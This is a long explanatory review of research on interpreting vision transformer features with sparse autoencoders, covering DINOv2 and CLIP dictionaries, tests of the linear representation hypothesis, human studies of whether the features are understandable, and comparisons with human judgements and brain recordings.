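For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important features included a type that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere", which is active over most of the picture but not on the animal. The feature becomes inactive when the animal is absent, so it isn't a background detector. To check what it depends on, the researchers covered random parts of each image, using 8,000 masked copies per explanation, and recorded the feature's activation. Covering the animal affected the activation most, although the feature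 is inactive there. A heatmap of the activations alone would have suggested that the classifier relied on the grass in the background.

Attention makes this possible because it can carry information about a fox to every other token. The classifier uses the average of the patch tokens as well as the class token, so evidence in the background patches also affects the classification. Fel and colleagues describe these features as learned negation, meaning that the object exists, but not here. The masking test supports the claim that the features depend on the object, but it doesn't show that the network computes anything like a logical "not". A signal for "fox in this image" that happens to be weak on the fox's own patches would produce the same maps.

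The 50 most important features for segmentation were all active along the contours of objects, such as an animal's ears, the edge of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin. A segmentation probe's output has to change at these contours, so it makes sense that the probe gives these features so much weight. Their directions were also more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen features.

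Fel and colleagues took the 100 features most important for depth and altered the images in five ways, for example by warping the perspective or by blurring small areas to remove shadows. The features fell into three loose groups according to which alterations affected them, though many responded to a mixture of cues. One group responds to perspective, such as converging lines, and another to shadows and gradual changes in lighting. A third responds to places where fine texture gives way to smooth surfaces, much like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. These groups may explain why DINOv2 scores highly on depth probes, because its tokens contain several of the cues from which a simple probe can estimate distance.

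### Registers

The DINOv2 model in this study has four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed them in 2023, after finding that large vision transformers often store information about the whole image in the tokens of a few uninformative background patches, which corrupts those tokens. Registers give the network somewhere else to store this information, and most applications ignore them afterwards. With 256 patches, a class token and four registers, each image has 261 tokens.

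Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's average activation at all 261 token positions. Hundreds of features were active only on registers. Judging by the images that activate them, these features seem to represent properties of the whole scene or of the camera, including lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections from water, wide-angle distortion and artistic style. Only one feature was exclusive to the class token, and it was active for every image, so it probably just marks that token as the class token. Probes that read only patch tokens or the class token could therefore underestimate how much information DINOv2 represents about lighting or blur.

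### CLIP's and DINOv2's features compared

Stevens and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2, using ImageNet for both. One CLIP feature responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the wave-patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 feature closest to the Brazil feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The one closest to the crash feature responded to only some of the crash pictures.

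Training on captions could well produce this difference, because the captions of photographs and cartoons of a crash share words. It may have produced CLIP's Spider-Man unit in the same way. DINOv2 is trained without captions, so its training doesn't link the images through shared words.

The evidence for the difference consists of example images. Stevens and colleagues also ran interventions, but on other features. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP for a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 in every patch of a beach scene, the segmentation probe relabelled the sand as ground or water and left the rest almost unchanged. In these examples, changing a single feature affected a classifier's answer in the expected way. The interventions don't test whether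 CLIP uses its "Brazil" feature to match captions, or whether DINOv2 represents accidents with several features together.

A dictionary can also lose information that the encoder has. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on the class tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP and on the sparse features of those tokens. For DINOv2, the sparse features raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes. CLIP's accuracy on the artistic images fell by only 1.8 points. If the autoencoders of Stevens and colleagues had a similar weakness, DINOv2 would look more tied to one visual style than it is.

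Olson and colleagues also found abstract categories in DINOv2. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, several species fall under "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category containing all the classes that activate it, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature that responds to three of four kinds of whale, and to nothing else, scores 0.75. Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 593 of about 490,000 features scored above 0.75, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's own units. In layer 36, 90 features responded to every class in a category containing several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

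Networks can therefore learn abstract features without text. Whales look alike, and so do warships, so a network can learn each group from images alone. Captions seem to add groups whose members look different, such as everything Brazilian. Even DINOv2's categories may partly reflect human judgment, because of how its developers chose the training images.

At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to a large set of unrelated classes. Features that matched complete categories became more common in later layers. These results come from a fully trained model, so they don't show when in training such features form. To find that out, researchers would have to fit dictionaries to training checkpoints of the encoder and separate changes in the encoder from ordinary differences between dictionaries.

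### Separate directions or mixtures of prototypes

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form holds that each token is a sum of a few directions from a large set, any two of which are nearly at right angles. Directions that overlap more interfere with each other. "Fur" and "ear" in the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so every ear would also look somewhat like fur. A real model has plenty of room for a better arrangement. Fel and colleagues searched numerically for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions and found a set in which no two had a similarity above 0.066.

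DINOv2's learned dictionary is less orderly. Most pairs of features are only weakly related, but some features form tight clusters, and others point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. The features also concentrate in some dimensions and barely use others. Three features, which indicate the left, right and bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset, although the hypothesis predicts that features are rarely active.

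Some of this evidence is compatible with separate directions. Activations can't be negative, so an axis from white to black needs a feature for each end. Fel and colleagues suggest that clusters could arise because tokens vary more in some dimensions than in others, which leads an autoencoder with a squared-error loss to put more features in those dimensions. Their rule that each feature must be an average of real tokens may add to the effect. Sparse reconstruction and edits such as removing sand also succeed, which supports directions, at least as a working approximation.

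Fel and colleagues' alternative is that a token is a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of prototypes from one group, for instance a group of animals or a group of colours. With $a_{ij}$ for prototype $j$ in group $i$, and $S$ for the few groups in use,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

Suppose the animal prototypes are rabbit $(2, 0)$ and fox $(0, 2)$, and the colour prototypes are brown $(1, 1)$ and white $(-1, 1)$. A token that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox has the animal part $(1.5, 0.5)$. If it is also half brown and half white, its colour part is $(0, 1)$, and the token is the sum of the two parts, $(1.5, 1.5)$. A concept is then a region around a prototype instead of a direction. A token can move towards "rabbit" only until its rabbit weight reaches 1, whereas it could move along a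 direction indefinitely. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors earlier described human concepts as regions of this kind.

The best theoretical argument for the proposal comes from attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together, which gives exactly the form above. But the vectors being averaged change with every image, so they aren't fixed prototypes for "rabbit" or "brown". The argument also leaves out the small network after attention, and it applies to any vision transformer. A more specific reason comes from DINOv2's objective. Its image-level and patch-level losses each compare tokens with 128,000 learned prototypes, which could encourage the encoder to arrange tokens as mixtures.

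Fel and colleagues report three experimental results, which they call preliminary. In the first, the straight line between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, as expected of a path made of real tokens. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the proposal, in which every token is a sum of mixtures from the same fixed groups. The set of such sums is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the proposal only if different tokens draw on different groups, as the full version allows.

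In the second, mixtures of only ten prototypes per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did, which supports the idea that each image's tokens occupy a small, bounded region. But the mixtures have an advantage if their ten prototypes can change with each image while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images. In the third, prototypes occurred together in blocks, as they should if they belong to separate groups.

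The groups also can't be identified from the tokens alone. A regular hexagon, for instance, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, and nothing about the hexagon shows which is right. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to use attention weights and earlier layers to recover the groups. The proposal is plausible, but it won't have a decisive test until someone does this.

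### Testing the assumptions behind the dictionaries

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of autoencoder on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained vision transformer, using three image collections for each encoder. The first kind used ReLU and a penalty, the second used top-k, and the third used matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones did not. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of encoder and image collection. Coherence measures how similar a dictionary's directions are to each other, and the hypothesis requires it to be low.

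| Autoencoder | Features active | Variance explained | Coherence | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

Under the hypothesis, sparse activations and low coherence should go together, but the sparser autoencoders had the more coherent dictionaries. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence against the hypothesis. The test is weak because the pattern comes mostly from differences between three autoencoder designs, and an autoencoder with half its features active is hardly sparse. For each encoder, the coherence of the ReLU dictionaries was also the same to four decimal places on all three image collections, which suggests that training had barely changed them from their random initial values.

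The explanation score estimates whether a feature has a meaning that can be put into words. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over the image. A language model writes a description of the feature from the captions and activations of five images, then uses it to predict the activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. No autoencoder averaged above 0.5, although all of them reconstructed the tokens well. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score dropped to about zero, so it does depend on the captions. But captions leave out much of what a patch contains, and a low score may reflect a poor caption more than a meaningless feature. The score had no strong correlation with reconstruction, sparsity or coherence, so a good result on those measures does not guarantee features that people can understand.

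### Annotated concepts and stability

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labels from people instead. Their images were bird photographs with annotated attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the images with that attribute. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of images activating the features that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the features). Suppose ten images show a striped belly, one feature is active on five of them, another is active on four of the rest, and neither is active on any other image. The first feature alone scores 0.67, and the two together score 0.95. Combinations did better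 than single features throughout, as expected if autoencoders split concepts across features.

A feature can match an attribute well by responding to a cue that accompanies it, so the researchers made pairs of images that differed in one respect. For example, an image generator removed the umbrellas from a street, or changed a bird's solid breast to a spotted one. In the bird's case, the "spotted" features should switch on and the "solid" ones should switch off. The score adds the two changes, so if 40% more images activate the "spotted" features and 30% fewer activate the "solid" ones, it is 0.7.

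Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. Several published measures failed the same comparison with untrained autoencoders. One measure, which rates the similarity of the images that activate a feature most strongly, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and another gave the untrained ones higher scores.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edited images. With top-k autoencoders for CLIP on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but they tested only 128 to 4,096 features on vectors for whole images. The dictionaries with 24,576 and 32,000 features describe patches from a much more varied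 collection, so they may need to be larger. Even the best dictionaries remained well below a supervised linear probe, so the encoder's vectors contained information about the attributes that a few features could not recover.

Fel and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders give inconsistent results from one training run to the next, so they tied their features to real tokens. This inconsistency matters most for claims that an encoder lacks a feature. Stevens and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 would be stronger with several dictionaries for each encoder, because one run might miss an "accident" feature that another finds.

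### Interventions turned back into pictures

The images that most activate a feature can share several properties. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) test which of these the feature represents by changing the feature in the patch tokens and using a trained decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image. One feature was most active on birds with pale tails, many of them in flight. Increasing it made the tail whiter but didn't change the pose, so the feature apparently represents the colour.

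To measure how much such pictures help, the researchers gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar images would activate it more. They tested 1,000 features per encoder and dataset, from DINOv3 and from SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies, in percent, for bird photographs and for ImageNet:

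| Evidence about the feature | DINOv3, birds | SigLIP 2, birds | DINOv3, ImageNet | SigLIP 2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| High activation, plus edited images | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All images | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

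The edited images usually raised scores by a point or two. Ordinary images with low activation helped more and are much easier to collect. The low scores for written descriptions are a reason to be cautious about the short labels that researchers often attach to features, especially where categories differ in small details.

Gu and colleagues also traced features of DINOv3's class token back to the patch features that influence them. The patch feature that most influenced one of these was another "Elsewhere" feature, so such features aren't limited to one dictionary or to DINOv2. Steering a class-token feature selectively required at least 32 patch features. The class-token feature's response grew with the strength of the edit up to a point, then levelled off. Fel and colleagues' mixtures would produce such a limit, but almost any network behaves erratically when its tokens move far from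 their normal range.

The edits didn't always work. The target feature moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases for class-token features, but in only 64.4% for single patch features. The autoencoder's direction may be slightly wrong, or the decoder's image may not match what the edited tokens represent. So a convincing picture of one feature's effect is weaker evidence than the same effect measured over many images.

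## How well people understand the learned features

Researchers usually choose labels such as "Brazil" and "Elsewhere" by looking at the images that activate a feature most. The person who chose a label can't easily test it, because the images that suggested it will also seem to confirm it. A fairer test is to show the same images to other people and check whether they can predict how the feature responds to a new image, or whether they describe the feature in similar words.

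### The forced-choice task and its flaw

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a large test of this kind on individual units. Each trial showed nine images that activated a unit strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant chose which of the new images activated the unit more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when the examples were synthetic feature visualisations. None of the newer networks had units easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

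A participant can pass this test without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the new images, the participant can infer that the other is the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this process of elimination helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images ranked around 25,000th of 50,000, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (a Base vision transformer with 32-pixel patches), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

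In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. But the reversal depends on the correction method, since the two are almost equal as a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, at 23/40 (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 (56.9%) for the transformer. The control is good evidence that raw scores from this task aren't comparable between models, but only weak evidence that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

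### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that give people no wrong option to rule out. They tested six vision transformers, two of which, one Small and one Base, were trained on labels. The other four were Base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which the researchers call foundation models because they are trained on large, general datasets and reused for many purposes. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder trained on each model.

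For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps over those photographs. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

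A heatmap of the new photograph determines the score for a click. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and $p_\mu$ the share with values no higher than the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ear and 80% of the pixels are below the map's average, so $p_\mu = 0.8$. A click on the ear at $p = 0.95$ scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.2 = 0.875$. A click on the grass at $p = 0.4$ scores 0.25.

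A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.35 on this map, and would average 0.5 only on a map where half the pixels are below the average. Random clicks therefore score lower on features with concentrated heatmaps, so the scale doesn't give those features an advantage.

They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and small crops around the places where the feature is strongest. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, according to a language model. These are the medians for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100:

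| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, Base | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Labels, Small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The label-trained Base model scored above all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small, given that descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19. CLIP was both one of the models evaluated and the model used for scoring here, but scoring with six other image-text models, including SigLIP, also placed the label-trained model first among the Base models and SigLIP last.

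People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People often thought they understood the features when they didn't. Much of the work on feature dictionaries uses DINOv2, so this is a good reason to distrust labels based on one researcher's impression.

### Properties that went with higher scores

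Models that did better on standard vision tasks did not have more understandable features. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with segmentation, and 0.12 with accuracy on Li and colleagues' object-binding test. None of these was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability and its interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish that, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and segmentation was −0.77, so there could still be a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

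Locality was the best predictor. They measured it on each heatmap $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ pixels with the Hoyer index,

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_1 / \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

With four pixels, the index is 1 if one pixel has all the activation, 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a feature confined to an ear gives people something definite to point at and name. But the locality measure, the evidence shown to participants and the scoring of their clicks all relied on the same kind of heatmap, so the correlation with localizability may partly result from the method. The correlations with the description measures are more independent.

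Agreement with people about broad categories also predicted the scores. On THINGS, a collection of similarity judgements about everyday objects, its correlations with the three measures were 0.84 to 0.85. On a second dataset of broad comparisons, they were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between species of butterfly, didn't predict the scores, and neither did relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

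The main analysis includes 27 correlations of this kind, one for each pairing of a property with one of the three measures. The THINGS results have p-values of 0.03 to 0.036, which would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. They suggest a hypothesis to test on a larger set of models.

### Limits of the ranking

The researchers' choice of features may favour the label-trained models. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they took the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's answer. This method produces comparable features for every model and suits someone who wants to understand a classifier's decisions. But the supervised models were trained on ImageNet classification, so their most important features may well stand for a class or one of its typical parts, which are easy to find and name. Features that DINOv2 needs for depth or outlines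 could go untested. Choosing features by their importance to a depth or segmentation probe would show whether the ranking changes.

The study also examined only the last representation of each model, where training on labels organises images most strongly by class. The models could rank differently on features from the middle layers, as they did in the tests of matching points between views.

The results also depend on how the heatmaps are made. Colin and colleagues made theirs by covering parts of an image, so for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features the correct click would be on the animal, not on the background where the feature is active. When they rescored the same clicks with another heatmap method, the label-trained Base model stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The label-trained Small model fell from 80.3 to 69.2, below DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2). An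 earlier abstract placed every foundation model below the supervised baselines. The October revision limits the main claim to models of the same size, and the rescoring supports this narrower claim better.

The result depends less on the autoencoders. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model and found matches for 50% to 84% of the original features. Keeping only the matched features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both label-trained models stayed ahead.

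These results don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in training data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar objectives but differ by 8.6 points in localizability. Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3's Gram anchoring, which preserves differences between patches, made its features more local. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in data and patch size. The study included no model trained to predict pixels.

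An automated test can rank models in the opposite order from a test with people. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects image encoders to language models and measures how accurately features locate image content. DINOv2 consistently did better than CLIP on this measure, although people were better at locating CLIP's features. A patch token can contain accurate local information in a form that people have trouble recognising.

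### Agreement with human similarity judgements

A model can resemble people without having features that people understand. Suppose a representation has two units, one for "animal" and one for "red". Replacing them with their sum and difference multiplies every distance between images by the same factor, so the model groups images exactly as before. But each unit now responds to a mixture of the two properties. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, in practice, networks with more human-like decisions didn't have more understandable units.

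In the THINGS data, about 12,000 participants looked at three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Researchers used the 4.7 million choices to estimate how similar people find 1,854 kinds of object. Representational similarity analysis ranks all pairs of objects by dissimilarity, once for people and once for a model, and correlates the two rankings. If gorilla and dog are the most similar pair in both rankings, followed by dog and lorry, then gorilla and lorry, the agreement is perfect even if the distances differ.

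In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks that differed only in their training labels. To make broad classes, they took the main directions of variation in a trained network's representation of ImageNet and split the images at the median of each, so three splits gave eight classes. Networks trained on eight classes agreed with human judgements substantially better than networks trained on the usual 1,000. When the classes were derived from CLIP, the eight-class network also agreed with human judgements better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3.

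Classes borrowed from CLIP could pass on what CLIP learned from captions, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these also scored higher on human similarity than networks trained on the 1,000 classes, though by a smaller margin than with the CLIP classes. The training target therefore clearly affects human similarity here. A higher score doesn't mean better vision in general, since training on eight classes does little to teach a network to separate breeds of dog. The study didn't test whether people could understand the networks' features. Such a test would directly examine the correlation with broad categories that Colin and colleagues found.

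Comparisons of existing models are harder to interpret. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports that CLIP and label-trained models matched the THINGS judgements while self-supervised ones were near chance, but the study didn't control for architecture or data. Results also depend on which layer is compared. Many self-supervised methods train an extra network and discard it afterwards. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026), at least one layer of that network consistently matched human judgements better than the encoder's last layer did. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out that similarity has no single definition and that people's judgements depend on the context. The odd-one-out task probably favours models organised by category.

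### Mixing labels with a model of the image

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective within one architecture. Their networks learn the joint probability of an image $x$ and its label $y$, which has two parts:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The training objective rewards classifying images correctly and giving real images a high probability. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance, from labels alone at 0 to images alone at 1. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$ and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and the image regions people use to recognise objects.

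The best $\alpha$ was intermediate on all six benchmarks, ranging from about 0.3 for image regions to 0.8 for uncertainty, with the other four near 0.5 or 0.6. If the best of the 11 settings were random for each benchmark, all six would still miss the two extremes about 30% of the time, so the clustering near the middle is better evidence than the absence of extremes. The training setup also explains part of the pattern, because a network trained at $\alpha = 1$ never learns to classify and so can't do best on tests that need a class as the answer. Shape bias kept rising with $\alpha$, so an intermediate setting presumably did best on that benchmark because the comparison also counted accuracy.

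The image-region benchmark shows that a model's similarity to people differs from how well people understand its features. For the benchmark, people clicked on the parts of a picture they found useful for recognition, while in the localizability task, people clicked where they expected a model's feature to be. Across the six transformers, the correlation between using the same regions as people and localizability was only 0.14.

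### Grouping objects as people do

Object grouping nearly reverses the ranking of the transformers. DINOv2, for example, is among the hardest models for people to interpret but among the most human-like at grouping. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used the task in which students judge whether two dots are on the same object. They trained a small network on each model's patch tokens to predict how long people took to answer. DINOv3 predicted the times best, MAE was intermediate, and label-trained models did worse. DINOv3 judged the dot pairs correctly 91.9% of the time, DINOv2 89.0%, and the better label-trained transformer 72.2%.

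DINOv2 and DINOv3 had far more training data, but among the transformers trained only on the common version of ImageNet, both self-supervised models still beat the label-trained one. MAE, which predicts pixels, reached 80.7%, DINO 76.5% and the label-trained model 70.6%. Adeli and colleagues also fine-tuned label-trained models to reproduce DINOv3's similarities between patches. This raised the models' accuracy by about 8 to 18 points and improved their predictions of reaction times. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of models because it changes the patch similarities and measures the effect.

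### Agreement with brain recordings

Learned features can also be compared with brain activity, and the match can change even when the training objective stays the same. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained several versions of DINOv3 and used linear fits to predict people's brain activity from the models' representations. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity in brain scans rose from 0.096 for the Small model to 0.107 for the Giant one. Longer training also raised the correlation, and training on everyday photographs gave better matches than training on satellite or microscope images.

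In Mehta and Bonner's matched runs, training with as few as eight classes equaled or exceeded 1,000-class training on recordings from higher visual areas in people and macaques. Training with classes based on raw pixel statistics did worse than no training, so broad classes help only if they divide images in a useful way.

*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives a series of glimpses of a scene, along a path like that of human eye movements, and predicts the representation of the next glimpse. The network matched activity in higher visual cortex better than networks of the same architecture trained to predict object classes or caption representations.

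It also outperformed several well-known vision models, but that comparison is less even because the researchers reported each network's best match over all its layers. For their own network, they also chose the best over all glimpses, which gave it more chances of a high score. Giving the network the eye's next movement helped it predict a scene's layout, but slightly worsened the best version's match with the brain.
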